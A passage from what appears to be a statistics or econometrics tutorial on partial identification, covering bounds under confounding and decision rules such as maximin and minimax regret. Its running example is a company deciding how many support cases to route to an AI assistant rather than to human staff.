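B could now be ahead by at most the logged gap of 20 points. If the assistant had instead received the harder cases, B would be ahead by at least 20 points, and the company could safely prefer B. The assumption would be false if staff had sorted the cases some other way, perhaps by giving the assistant those that a colleague had already failed to resolve.

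| Assumption | Success rate of A | Success rate of B | B minus A, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33–73% | 30–90% | −43 to 57 |
| A person would solve every case the assistant would | 63–73% | 30–63% | −43 to 0 |
| The assistant would solve every case a person would | 33–63% | 63–90% | 0 to 57 |
| The assistant got cases at least as easy | 55–73% | 30–75% | −43 to 20 |
| The assistant got cases at least as hard | 33–55% | 75–90% | 20 to 57 |
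| Routing was as good as random | 55% | 75% | 20 |

An instrumental variable affects which action is chosen but is unrelated to the average outcome that either action would produce. Suppose two managers each oversaw 5,000 of the cases, assigned at random. One sent 35% to the assistant and the other 45%, and under both managers A solved 55% of its cases and B solved 75%. Each manager's records give bounds on the same two success rates, so the true rates must satisfy both sets. The tighter bounds on A, 36% to 71%, come from the first manager's records, and the tighter bounds on B, 34% to 89%, come from the second's. Together they put B's success rate minus A's between −37 and 53 percentage points.

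The width fell only from 100 to 90 points because the managers behaved so similarly. If one manager had sent every case to a person and the other had sent every case to the assistant, the set would have shrunk to a single value. The assumption fails if the managers' cases differed in difficulty, or if one manager also coached staff better. Sometimes the two sets of bounds do not overlap, which shows that the assumption is false.

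Researchers often disagree about whether an instrument is valid, as Manski and Pepper observe in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*. They suggest a weaker version, the monotone instrumental variable, which only requires average outcomes to rise or stay level as the variable increases. Another option is to assume a limit on how much hidden confounders could have changed the odds of each action.

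### Actions that the log never shows

Poor coverage can leave a success rate unidentified even without a hidden confounder. For example, if every disputed payment goes to a person, the bounds on B's success rate for disputed payments run from 0 to 1.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) applies the same reasoning to policies that would take actions the logging policy never took. It splits a new policy's value into a part from decisions the log covers, which the log identifies, and a part from uncovered decisions. Without further assumptions, the second part is limited only by the outcome's lowest and highest possible values. The bounds on a new policy's success rate are therefore 2 percentage points apart if 2% of its decisions are uncovered, and 100 points apart if all of them are.

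Smoothness across situations can narrow this range. It means that similar situations have similar average outcomes. If μ(x) is an action's success rate in situation x, and d measures the distance between situations, the assumption is

|μ(x) − μ(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

A smaller L is a stronger assumption. The success rate in an uncovered situation x must be within L · d(x, x′) of the success rate in each covered situation x′, and the bounds are the tightest of these limits. Suppose the assistant has only handled payment disputes of up to €100, and solves 70% of those at €100. If its success rate can change by at most 10 points for every €50, it would solve between 50% and 90% of €200 disputes. At €500 the assumption gives no information. The assumption would be false if, for example, banks required a second approval above €150 and the success rate suddenly dropped there.

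Logged records can show that a smoothness assumption is false in the situations they cover, but it may take many records to do so. In simulated logs that Khan and colleagues drew from a yeast data set, a fitted model satisfied L = 1 in 78.5% of logs with 1,000 records and in none with 3,000. L = 2 passed in almost every log of 5,000 records but failed in about 89% of logs of 10,000. A value of L that passes such checks may still be wrong in the gap, where there are no records to test it against. The bounds also assume that the log gives correct success rates for covered situations, so smoothness alone does not deal with hidden confounding.

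### The Law of Decreasing Credibility

Under Manski's law, conclusions from the narrower sets in the table are less credible because they rest on stronger assumptions. Random routing implies that the assistant's cases were at least as easy as the others, but they could also have been easier without random routing. The assumption of random routing therefore cannot be more likely to be true than the weaker assumption.

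The law ranks assumptions only when one implies the other. It cannot settle whether the company should trust monotone response more than an instrument, or how much credibility to give up for a narrower set. Manski presents this as a dilemma for anyone working with a given dataset, though better data can ease it. Molinari advises starting with the bounds from the data alone, adding assumptions one at a time, and reporting how each changes the set. A reader who rejects one assumption can then go back to the last set they accept.

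Manski also criticises researchers who avoid the dilemma by changing the question. For example, the first manager solved 62% of cases overall and the second 64%. If the second would send the assistant every case that the first would, plus another 10% of all cases, the 2-point gain must come from those extra cases, and B is 20 points better on them. Economists call this a local average treatment effect. It is precise, but it covers only a tenth of the cases, and the difference over all cases could still be anywhere from −37 to 53 points. The local effect would be the right quantity if the company only wanted the first manager to route cases as the second does, but it is a poor guide to whether the assistant should take every case.

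### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

A common objection to partial identification is that the bounds are too wide to act on, and the no-assumption bounds on the support log are a fair example. Byambadalai (2024), in *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness*, finds the same problem when comparing whole policies. Without further assumptions, the bounds on the gain from switching policies always include zero. They are narrower when the switch changes the action in fewer cases, because only those cases can contribute to the gain. If the company moved a single product with 5% of its cases from A to B, the bounds on the change in its overall success rate would be only 5 percentage points wide, but the company still wouldn't know whether the rate would rise or fall.

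One credible assumption can sometimes show whether an effect is positive or negative. Richardson and colleagues use a hypothetical study of 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. In each group 500 died, which is 36% of those who took the drug and 83% of those who did not. With no assumptions, the drug's effect on the risk of death lies between −70 and 30 percentage points. If the patients who chose AZT were on average at least as ill as the others, an assumption called monotone selection, the upper bound falls to −48 points, so the drug saves lives. The assumption is enough here because the treated patients did better despite being at least as ill. In the support log, the assistant may have done better because its cases were easier, so the same assumption may not hold.

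Manski and Pepper, in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, used test scores as a monotone instrument to bound the effect of schooling on wages. This assumption had little power by itself, but it gave fairly tight bounds when combined with monotone response and monotone selection. Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, combined monotone response and selection with the assumption that each extra year of schooling adds less to wages than the one before. Their upper bounds fell within the range of earlier point estimates, which had relied on linear wage functions. In both studies, the useful bounds depended on several assumptions holding at once.

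Bounds can also be useful for untried actions. Higbee used an experiment that offered households in rural Kenya an electricity connection at one of four prices, including 15,000 and 25,000 shillings. Nobody was offered 20,000, but if demand falls as the price rises, take-up at 20,000 must lie between take-up at those two prices. Higbee also assumed that demand falls more slowly at higher prices, which lowers the upper bound to the average of the two take-up rates. With these bounds, a policy that minimised the largest possible regret gave over 97% of the population a price that nobody in the experiment had been offered.

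Khan and colleagues tested bounds that assume smoothness on records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles at random. They removed records to imitate a policy that never showed some articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, then bounded the click rates of policies that did show them. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the bounds without smoothness. Extrapolating from a fitted model overestimated the click rates. The method is less promising when situations have very many features, because most situations are then far apart and the bounds are loose. This could easily happen with the full text of support conversations.

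Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the decision to the assumptions it requires. In the Yahoo data, one policy was sure to reach a click rate of at least 4.5% if L was no more than 0.5, so the site's managers could ask whether that much smoothness was believable. Similarly, to be sure that B is better, the support company would need an assumption as strong as the assistant having received the harder cases. If it can defend only the assumption that the assistant's cases were at least as easy, B could be anywhere from 43 points worse to 20 points better, and the company needs a rule for choosing under that uncertainty.

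## Choosing when the best action is unknown

Without assumptions about how cases were routed in the past, the support company knows only that a person (A) would solve between 33% and 73% of all cases, and the assistant (B) between 30% and 90%. Either could be the better action. Decision theorists call this situation ambiguity because the company can list the possible success rates but has no agreed probabilities for them.

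Several rules can turn such a list into a decision. They agree whenever the data reveal the better action. Otherwise they generally lead to different decisions, as *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) shows, extending a result of Manski's. The company has to choose the rule itself, because the log contains no evidence about which is right.

### Four rules

Let a and b be the success rates that A and B would have over all cases. Each possible pair (a, b) is a state of the world. Every combination within the two ranges is possible, because A's unseen outcomes and B's unseen outcomes belong to different cases. Suppose the staff who sorted the cases have left, so the company must send every case to A, every case to B, or a random share q to B and the rest to A. A split would solve a fraction (1 − q)a + qb of the cases.

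A company willing to state a prior can maximise expected value. If it thinks every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely for the unseen cases, it expects half of them to succeed. A's expected rate is then 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 53% and B's is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60%, so the company sends every case to B.

Maximin ranks actions only by their worst possible value. That value is 33% for A and 30% for B, so every case goes to A.

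Minimax regret compares choices by their largest regret. The regret of a choice in a given state is the success rate of the best action in that state minus the success rate of the choice. If the company sends every case to A, its largest regret is 90 − 33 = 57 points. If it sends every case to B, its largest regret is 73 − 30 = 43 points. Splitting cases between A and B can reduce the largest regret further, and it is smallest when 57% of cases go to B.

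The last rule compares every policy with one fixed baseline and picks the policy whose lowest possible gain over it is highest. The baseline's gain over itself is always zero, so the company leaves it only for a policy that cannot be worse. B could be 43 points worse than A, and A could be 57 points worse than B, so the company stays with whichever action it names as the baseline. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) counts this as a drawback because the decision-maker has to specify and defend the baseline. Even "treat nobody" is not a neutral baseline. D'Adamo shows that it makes the rule pessimistic about the effect of treatment, so the rule requires stronger evidence to treat anyone.

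| Rule | Choice | Lowest possible success rate | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest logged average | All to B | 30% | 43 points |
| Expected value, even prior | All to B | 30% | 43 points |
| Maximin | All to A | 33% | 57 points |
| Minimax regret | 57% to B, 43% to A | 31.3% | 24.5 points |
| Worst-case gain over A | All to A | 33% | 57 points |

Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, compares a longer list of decision rules, including maximax, which picks the action with the highest possible value, and the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks actions by a weighted average of their best and worst values. Cui applied the rules to survey data on 3,010 young men, using a nearby college as an instrument for education beyond high school. The lower bound on the effect of that education on earnings was above zero for only 323 of them. For one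 man whose bounds included zero, maximax recommended further education, while maximin and minimax regret without splitting recommended against it. Cui concludes that a decision rule can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion.

Minimax regret requires only bounds on the difference in payoff between two actions, whereas maximin requires the lower bound on each action's payoff. Cui illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine. A player who knows only the range of possible differences between the arms' payoffs may favour one arm, then switch to the other after learning the range of each arm's payoff.

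### The minimax-regret share

*Diversified Treatment Under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009) uses minimax regret to argue for splitting people between treatments when the best one is unknown. To derive the split for two actions, A and B, let M(B) be the most by which B could beat A, and M(A) the most by which A could beat B.

If B is better, the best policy sends everything to B and achieves b. The split's regret is b − [(1 − q)a + qb] = (1 − q)(b − a), which is at most (1 − q)M(B). If A is better, the regret is q(a − b), which is at most qM(A). The largest regret of the split is therefore the larger of

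(1 − q)M(B) and qM(A).

Raising q lowers the first quantity and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting (1 − q)M(B) = qM(A) gives

q = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)],

and the largest regret is then M(A)M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]. On the support log M(B) is 0.57 and M(A) is 0.43, so B's share is 57% and the largest regret is 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.245.

Sending every case to one action risks a large error if the other action is better, and makes no error otherwise. Splitting the cases makes some error whichever action is better but avoids large ones, and Manski compares it to diversifying a financial portfolio. If the bounds exclude zero, one of M(A) and M(B) is zero and the formula sends every case to the better action. When the log records details of the cases, each type of case can have its own split. Cui shows that the regret guarantee for the whole policy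 is then the average of the guarantees for the types.

### Return and regret

Reinforcement learning researchers call the value of a policy its return. In a single environment it makes no difference whether a learner maximises return or minimises regret. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own, and the best achievable return is a fixed number. Jiang and Xie point out that the two objectives separate once pessimism enters. If several environments M fit the data, the pessimistic learner solves

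max over π of min over M of J_M(π),

while the learner that minimises worst-case regret solves

min over π of max over M of [J_M(π*_M) − J_M(π)],

where π*_M is the best policy in environment M. The best achievable return now varies with M. The environment in which a policy earns least is often one in which every policy earns little, and there the policy's regret may be small.

Maximin gives an odd result for the support log. It chooses A because A's worst-case success rate is 33% and B's is 30%. These rates assume that each action would have failed in every case where the company did not see it tried. If that is true, choosing A over B gains 3 points. But if B would have solved all its unseen cases and A none, choosing A lowers the success rate by 57 points, and maximin does not take this possible loss into account.

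The maximin choice is also fragile. Suppose the company learns that the assistant would have solved at least a tenth of the cases that went to a person. B's lower bound rises from 30% to 36%, and maximin moves the entire workload from A to B. The minimax-regret share for B rises only from 57% to 61%.

Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference between guarding against low return and guarding against regret with two actions that have the same largest regret. The pessimistic rule, maximin, picks the action with the higher lower bound, but an even mixture halves the largest regret. For example, if A's return lies between 40% and 60% and B's between 30% and 70%, maximin always chooses A and could fall 30 points short of B, while an even mixture could fall at most 15 points short of the better action.

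Using a pessimism penalty to turn an estimate into a lower bound therefore means choosing maximin. This choice matters little when the only uncertainty comes from finite data, because all the rules converge on the same action as records accumulate. When the bounds reflect unseen outcomes, more records never eliminate the gap between them, so the rules continue to disagree. The three-line argument for lower bounds still holds if L is a valid identification bound, but it guarantees only that a company that picks A does at most 90 − 30 = 60 points worse than it would have done with B, whereas minimax regret limits the shortfall to 24.5 points.

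Jiang and Xie treat the objective as a design choice that should reflect preferences, and recommend analysing an algorithm under the measure it optimises. They also discuss gain over a reference policy, which is useful in practice because the learned policy is never worse than the reference as long as the true environment is among those considered. A developer who uses a pessimism penalty against confounding should be able to explain why the lowest possible value matters more than the largest possible mistake. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as a minimum standard of service that the company must not breach.

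### Decisions that cannot be split

A health agency can give different treatments to different patients, but a clinician with one patient has to pick one. Many policies are similar, and Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, note that randomising can be difficult in practice. When splitting is impossible, the minimax-regret rule for known bounds is to choose the option with the smaller largest regret, as Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) describe in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*. The support company would choose B, with a largest regret of 43 points, compared with 24.5 if it could split.

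Cui shows that this version amounts to comparing the midpoints of the bounds, which are 53% for A and 60% for B. It therefore leads to the same decision as the even prior and loses much of what distinguishes minimax regret.

The decision can also depend on tiny differences, as a paradox from Cui shows. A treatment raises the success rate by 20 points in two equally large groups. There is no hidden confounder, but the analyst does not know this and uses instrumental-variable bounds. In Cui's model, the bounds on the effect are −29.3 to 30.7 points in one group and −30.2 to 29.8 in the other, so the rule without splitting treats the first group and wrongly leaves the second untreated. If the analyst had ignored the groups, the bounds would have been −29.8 to 30.2, and the rule would have correctly treated everyone. Splitting nearly removes the problem, because the formula would treat 51.1%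 of the first group and 49.6% of the second. Cui suggests starting from a standard analysis and using the bounds to check or improve it.

### Is minimax regret cautious?

Suppose long experience shows that A is worth 0.6 per case, while B is untried and could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Then M(B) is 0.4 and M(A) is 0.6, so minimax regret sends 40% of cases to B, while maximin sends none. Similarly, in Manski's model of drug dosage, where both benefits and side effects increase with the dose, even a clinician who cannot split patients between doses sometimes minimises maximum regret by prescribing a dose that no trial has studied.

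B's share falls when B could do serious harm. If B could be as bad as −10, M(A) rises to 10.6 and B's share drops to 0.4/11, or 3.6%. If B could be as bad as −1,000, its share is 0.04%. The largest regret is always below M(B), so the average loss from trying B stays under 0.4 per case however harmful B might be, and 0.4 is the most the company could lose per case by ignoring a good B.

This does offer protection, but it differs from what most people mean by caution. B always gets some of the cases if there is any chance that it is better. The rule also gives possible gains as much weight as possible losses. If B could be worth anything from 0 to 10, M(B) is 9.4 and B gets 94% of the cases, with no evidence in its favor beyond that upper bound. A careless or exaggerated bound therefore shifts the decision. D'Adamo calls the attitude behind minimax regret "opportunistic", as opposed to optimistic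 or pessimistic.

The protection also covers only the average over many separate cases. When B could be worth −10, a split of 1,000 cases sends about 36 to B, and each of those could go very badly. If the action is a single irreversible step, such as deleting the company's old customer records, there are no other cases to average over. A lottery that takes the step with probability 3.6% has the same expected regret as the split, but the company would bear either all of the harm or none.

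Without the lottery, minimax regret would favor leaving the records alone, because the possible loss of 10.6 is larger than the possible missed gain of 0.4. But if A were worth 0.4 and B anything from 0 to 1, the largest regret would be 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the rule would favor B even though it is irreversible. The calculation leaves out the value of waiting for more information unless the analyst adds waiting as an option.

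The formula also fails if a little use of B can do most of the damage, because its derivation assumes that harm grows in proportion to B's share. For example, one faulty repair might corrupt a database that all customers share, and then sending 3.6% of cases to B could be almost as harmful as sending all of them. For shared or irreversible harms, maximin or worst-case gain over a safe baseline usually fits better.

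A company can make minimax regret more protective by changing how it measures losses. Manski works out the case where welfare is the logarithm of the average outcome, so that a loss matters more when outcomes are already poor. On the support bounds, B's share falls slightly, from 57% to 52%. A more direct method is to count a loss from wrongly using B as k times as bad as an equal loss from wrongly using A. The same derivation gives

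q = M(B) / [M(B) + kM(A)].

With k = 3 the assistant would get 31% of the support cases, and with k = 10 it would get 12%. As k grows, the rule approaches the worst-case gain over A rule, which uses B only when B cannot be worse. Choosing k is a moral or commercial judgement that cannot be derived from the logs, but stating k lets other people dispute it. A developer who tunes a penalty coefficient for performance makes the same judgement without stating it.

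### Learning from a split

A random split is also an experiment. Manski proposes adaptive diversification for planners who face a new group of cases in each period. The planner applies minimax regret to the first group, observes the outcomes, recalculates the bounds and sets a new share for the next group.

Suppose the support company gets 1,000 new cases a week and sends a random 57% of them to B in the first week. As with the coin-toss experiment described earlier, 1,000 cases are enough to show which action is better, and the company uses that action for every case from the second week. In the first week, it solves about 86 fewer cases than if it had used the better action from the start, whichever action that is: 570 × 0.15 if past routing was sorted, or 430 × 0.20 if it was as good as random.

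Maximin sends every case to A. If the logged cases were routed at random, this solves 200 fewer cases in every 1,000 than sending them to B would. The new records raise A's lower bound to 55%, but they contain no attempts by the assistant, so B's lower bound stays at 30% and the company never learns that B is better. For decisions that are frequent, reversible and quick to show results, this lack of new evidence about B seems a stronger reason to prefer minimax regret than the regret guarantee.

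The share in each period depends only on the regret of that period's cases. Under Manski's version, early customers are not treated worse for the benefit of later ones, as they might be in an experiment designed purely for information, and any learning is a by-product. The method assumes that each new group responds to the actions in the same way as the last, but an update to the assistant could make the first week's results a poor guide to the second. If outcomes take months to appear, many groups will be assigned using the original split before the company learns anything.

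### How an extra option changes the choice

Regret depends on the best available action, so adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose there are three actions whose payoffs depend on which of two states is true, and the choice cannot be split between actions.

| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret, only A and B available | Largest regret, all three available |
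|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 10 | – | 8 |

When only A and B are available, minimax regret picks A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 from 5 to 10, which doubles A's possible shortfall in that state and switches the choice to B. Many theorists regard this switch as irrational, since C is not chosen and the payoffs of A and B have not changed. Maximin picks B with or without C.

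A defender can reply that C does carry relevant information, because getting nothing in state 2 is a worse mistake when 10 was available than when the most available was 5. This argument makes sense if the aim is to stay close to the best achievable result, which is Manski's reason for using the rule. It is less convincing if the company cares only about what it receives.

Splitting does not remove the effect. With A and B alone, the best split gives B 45%. With C available, it gives A 44%, C 56% and B nothing.

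The support company's decision also depends on which options are available. Suppose the staff who sorted the cases return, so the old routing is again an option. It solved 63% of cases, a figure that involves no unseen outcomes. Under minimax regret, staff would now route about 72% of cases as before, and the other 28% would go straight to the assistant, with none going straight to a person. The largest regret would be about 19 points. Maximin would keep the old routing for every case, because its known 63% is higher than the other options' worst cases of 33% and 30%. Whoever controls the list of options can influence the result, so it is best to settle which options are feasible before calculating anything.

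### Unequal treatment of equals

A split gives customers with identical records different treatments. Manski reports that people readily accept diversification in investment or production but find it controversial when it is applied to human beings. The objection is that equals deserve equal treatment, whatever the consequences.

Manski answers that the split respects the principle before the draw, when every customer has the same chance of each treatment, but violates it afterwards, when some have received A and others B. The regret calculation cannot settle whether equal chances are enough, because that is an ethical question. Uniform treatment has its own risk under ambiguity, since everyone gets the worse action if the wrong one is chosen. The objection is strongest when the stakes are high and individuals can compare their treatment, and weak when a company divides printer faults between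 two repair methods.

### Changes of plan

A decision rule is dynamically consistent if someone who uses it to plan what to do after each possible observation still wants to follow the plan when the time comes. Minimax regret can be inconsistent even when the planner learns nothing new. Suppose a planner must first accept or decline C from the table above and, after declining, choose between A and B. When all three options are available, the planner intends to decline C and take B. But after the planner declines C, A has a smaller maximum regret than B, so the planner takes A.

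Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, trace this kind of difficulty to the unsettled question of whether the menu against which regret is measured should still include forgone opportunities. In the example, continuing to count C would preserve the plan. Earlier work on regret over time had left such options out, but Halpern and Leung characterise when including them guarantees a form of dynamic consistency.

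A plan made before seeing the data can also look wrong afterwards. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) discusses an experiment in which a fair coin assigns 1,100 people to two treatments. Before seeing any data, the planner adopts a rule that minimises maximum regret over every possible pair of success rates. The rule scores each treatment by multiplying the number of people who received it by the amount its observed success rate exceeds one half, then picks the treatment with the higher score. If 1,000 people get the old treatment and 55% succeed, while 100 get the new one and 99% succeed, the old treatment scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and the new one scores 100 × 0.49 = 49. The rule picks the old treatment, although the new one's success rate was 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points.

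Lim and Park prove that any prior that justifies this rule must put all its weight on states where the two treatments differ by about 2.3 points, which the data practically rule out. The example is extreme, since a fair coin would almost never divide 1,100 people so unevenly. But in simulations with 1,000 people, Lim and Park found an appreciable chance that the rule keeps the old treatment when a standard one-sided test favours the new one, especially when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

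Their remedy is to plan with the later decision in mind. For each possible dataset, the planner specifies the set of states that would still be credible, such as a confidence region, and applies minimax regret to that set. This guarantees that the later choice agrees with the plan. The calculations for the support company already work this way, because they start from the states that remain possible after the company has seen its log.

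Maximin can also lead to changes of plan. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) reports Epstein and Le Breton's proof that dynamic inconsistency arises for essentially every rule that does not maximise expected utility. Defenders of maximin therefore cannot raise this objection against minimax regret alone.

### The case for a prior

Maximising expected value under a single prior avoids both the menu effect and the changes of plan. A third option cannot alter the expected values of the first two, and a decision-maker who updates the prior by Bayes' rule will want to follow the original plan. These advantages explain why many economists treat expected utility as the standard of rational choice.

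It is hard to justify letting a prior decide, because, as Christensen and colleagues stress, no amount of data will correct its guesses about unseen outcomes. Suppose an analyst expects that the assistant would have solved half of the cases that went to a person, which puts B's overall rate at 60%. If the analyst also expects that a person would have solved 65% of the cases that went to the assistant, A's overall rate is 59% and every case goes to B. Raising that second guess by 5 points, to 70%, puts A's rate at 61% and sends every case to A instead.

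A Bayesian can answer that minimax regret also relies on a prior, and a strange one. Lim and Park use the standard result that a minimax-regret rule also maximises expected value under a "least favourable" prior, when one exists. For the support company, that prior allows only two worlds. In one, with probability 43%, the assistant would have solved every unseen case and a person would have solved none. In the other, with probability 57%, the reverse is true. A split is acceptable because A and B have equal expected values under this prior, but nobody at the company believes the prior.

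The company does not have to believe the least favourable prior, which results from guarding against the largest mistake and is not meant as a forecast. Still, the Bayesian is right that the 57% share has a weakness, since it depends on two extreme worlds that the company's staff may have good reason to dismiss. If they do, ignoring those reasons wastes information.

The company can use beliefs that fall short of a full prior. Lim and Park describe criteria that consider a whole set of priors and minimise the largest expected regret across the set. A simpler option is to narrow the bounds with whatever the staff can agree on. Suppose they cannot agree on any probabilities but all accept that a person would have solved 50–80% of the assistant's cases, and that the assistant would have solved 40–60% of the cases people handled. A's overall rate then lies between 53% and 65%, and B's between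 54% and 66%. The minimax-regret share for B falls only from 57% to 54%, but the largest regret falls from 24.5 points to 6.

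## Minimax regret when bounds must be estimated

The company's 57% split is calculated as if the bounds were known, although they are estimates from the log. This causes no difficulty if the company makes no assumptions about routing. The split then equals the share of logged cases that the assistant solved or a person failed to solve, which is (3,000 + 2,700) / 10,000. That share is an unbiased estimate of the split the company would choose with unlimited data. Manski showed in 2007 that any unbiased estimate of this kind minimises maximum regret exactly, even in a small sample, as Yata (2023) notes in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*.

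The problem is harder when an assumption narrows the bounds so much that their width is comparable to the sampling error, because the company must then account for both sources of uncertainty.

### A noisy estimate and an unknown sign

Montiel Olea and colleagues study a policy maker who chooses what share of a population gets a new policy, while the rest keep the status quo. Let θ be the true state of the world and U(θ) the new policy's benefit over the status quo, which may be negative. The data Y follow a normal distribution with mean m(θ) and known variance, where m is a known function. Real data are rarely exactly normal, but averages from large samples come close. Two different states can have the same m(θ), with U positive in one and negative in the other. Unlimited data would then determine m(θ) but not which policy is better.

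In their main example, a country is considering a policy already tried elsewhere. It has effect estimates from several other countries, and it assumes that effects vary smoothly with the countries' characteristics, by at most C per unit of distance. If the nearest country is a distance d away, the effect at home is within a bias limit k = C · d of the effect there. A confounded log has the same structure if the company can put a limit on how far hidden confounders have moved the estimated gap between A and B.

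### What dominance and maximin can settle

Admissibility is the weakest test of a decision rule. A rule fails if some other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The test is useful when the data identify the effect. With a single normal estimate, it leaves only rules that adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds some cut-off.

Under partial identification, Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible. Suppose rule 2 did at least as well as rule 1 in every state. For any value of m(θ) that leaves the sign of U open, rule 2 must adopt at least as often as rule 1 in states where U is positive, and at most as often in states where U is negative. The data have the same distribution in all states with that m(θ), so the two rules must adopt equally often on average. If this holds across an open range of means and the data are normal, the rules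 must be the same. Even a rule that adopts a policy only when the estimate is very negative is therefore admissible, and rejecting it requires a stronger criterion.

Maximin is stronger, but it can make the data irrelevant when it judges a whole rule before the data arrive. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that never adopting the new policy is maximin, whatever the data, if the status quo's worst possible welfare is the same across all states as across those where the new policy is no better. Adoption cannot help in those states, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's worst welfare, and never adopting guarantees that much. If the status quo's value is known, the condition holds whenever the new policy might be no better.

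If both policies could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin. The support company faces a similar problem, because every rule scores zero in a world where neither people nor the assistant could solve any case. Pessimism penalties apply maximin only after the data have narrowed the possibilities, so the choices they produce depend on the log, and these results are not direct evidence against them.

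### Why a wide bias limit calls for hedging

Consider one estimate with standard error σ and bias limit k, and suppose the policy maker follows its sign. If the estimate has true mean μ, the effect at home could be as high as μ + k. The rule wrongly rejects the policy with probability Φ(−μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its expected regret is then

(μ + k) · Φ(−μ/σ).

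At μ = 0 this is k/2, and its slope there is 1/2 − k/(σ√(2π)). The slope is zero when k = σ√(π/2), or about 1.25 standard errors.

Below that limit, the worst case has a positive μ. The estimate usually has the right sign, and mistakes come from sampling noise, so following the estimate's sign is the only minimax-regret rule. Above the limit, the worst case has a negative μ. The policy would help the target population, but the estimate usually has the wrong sign, and a more precise estimate would have the wrong sign more often. Adopting the policy for only part of the population, or with some probability, reduces this regret.

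When the bias limit is wide, the hardest case is μ = 0 with a true effect of either k or −k. The data cannot distinguish these two states, so no rule can guarantee a regret below k/2. A rule achieves k/2 if it adopts half the time on average when μ = 0 and its regret is no higher than k/2 in any other state. Infinitely many rules meet both requirements, so the minimax-regret rule is not unique.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for problems with several estimates, provided that U and m are linear and the set of possible states is convex and symmetric, meaning that reversing every effect in a possible state gives another possible state. The optimal rules they study combine the estimates into one weighted sum, the optimal index. If the bounds are wide enough, any minimax-regret rule that adopts more as this index rises must sometimes randomise. Rules without explicit randomisation can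 come close to the same guarantee, for instance by using trailing digits of the data as a lottery. But these rules switch back and forth between adopting and not adopting as the estimate rises, which would make them hard to defend in public.

One optimal rule randomises least. For a single estimate Y, it rejects the policy below −ρ, adopts it fully above ρ, and in between adopts it for a share

(Y + ρ) / (2ρ), where ρ is the positive solution of ρ = k · [2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1].

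The 2026 version of the paper prints the bracket as 1 − 2Φ(ρ/σ) in its statement of the country example. The sign is wrong, because this expression is negative for every positive ρ. The sign is correct in the paper's appendix and in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (Qiu and Stoye, 2026). Any other optimal rule that rises symmetrically with the index, and most steeply near zero, must randomise over a wider range.

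### The country example in numbers

Montiel Olea and colleagues calibrate the example to two other countries. The nearer country is 7.5 units away and C is 2.5, so the bias limit is 18.75. The estimate from that country has a standard error of 3.9, which puts the threshold for hedging at about 4.9. The bias limit is far above this threshold, and ρ is almost exactly 18.75.

Yata derived a different minimax-regret rule for a general class of problems with two policies. When the bounds are wide, the rule is equivalent to adding random noise to the index and following the sign of the result. Here the noise has a standard deviation of 14.4, so the policy maker acts as if the estimate were nearly four times as noisy as it is. Yata's explanation is that a fixed rule applied to precise data is so predictable that in some state it nearly always makes the wrong choice, with a large loss.

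| Estimate from the nearer country | Follow the sign | Least-randomising rule | Yata's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 77% | 76% |
| 18.75 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Largest expected regret | 12.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The example also shows a weakness of both hedging rules. They ignore the second country's estimate because, near the hardest case, the nearer country alone determines the bounds. Yet the second country is only slightly farther away, at 7.9 units, and its estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 2.4. Suppose the estimates are 5 from the nearer country and −25 from the other. The first puts the effect at home between −13.75 and 23.75, and the second puts it between −44.75 and −5.25. Together the estimated bounds are entirely negative, but the least-randomising rule still gives the policy to 63%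 of the population. Its guarantee holds, but it concerns the worst state before any data arrive, so it is of little use to a policy maker who already has both estimates.

### How much bias a cautious system can ignore

In the support log, B leads by 20 points with a standard error of 0.94 points. Suppose the company can justify a limit on how far confounding has moved that gap. The amount of confounding it can ignore depends on the size of the log.

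| Logged cases | Standard error of the gap | Largest bias limit the company can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.94 points | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 points | 0.12 points |

Under minimax regret, the company can therefore act as if there were no confounding when the bias limit is small. The amount of bias it can ignore shrinks as the log grows, so more data can require more caution about confounding, even though it reduces a penalty for sampling error.

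A bias limit above the threshold does not always lead to a split either. If the company assumes the bias is at most 15 points, the gap is still at least 5 points in B's favour, and the least-randomising rule sends every case to B. If the limit is 35 points, just enough to include the sorted-routing world, the rule sends 79% to B. In that world the company would lose 11.8 points in success rate, compared with 15 if it followed the sign of the estimate. Splitting cases reduces the loss only slightly when the estimate strongly favours the wrong action.

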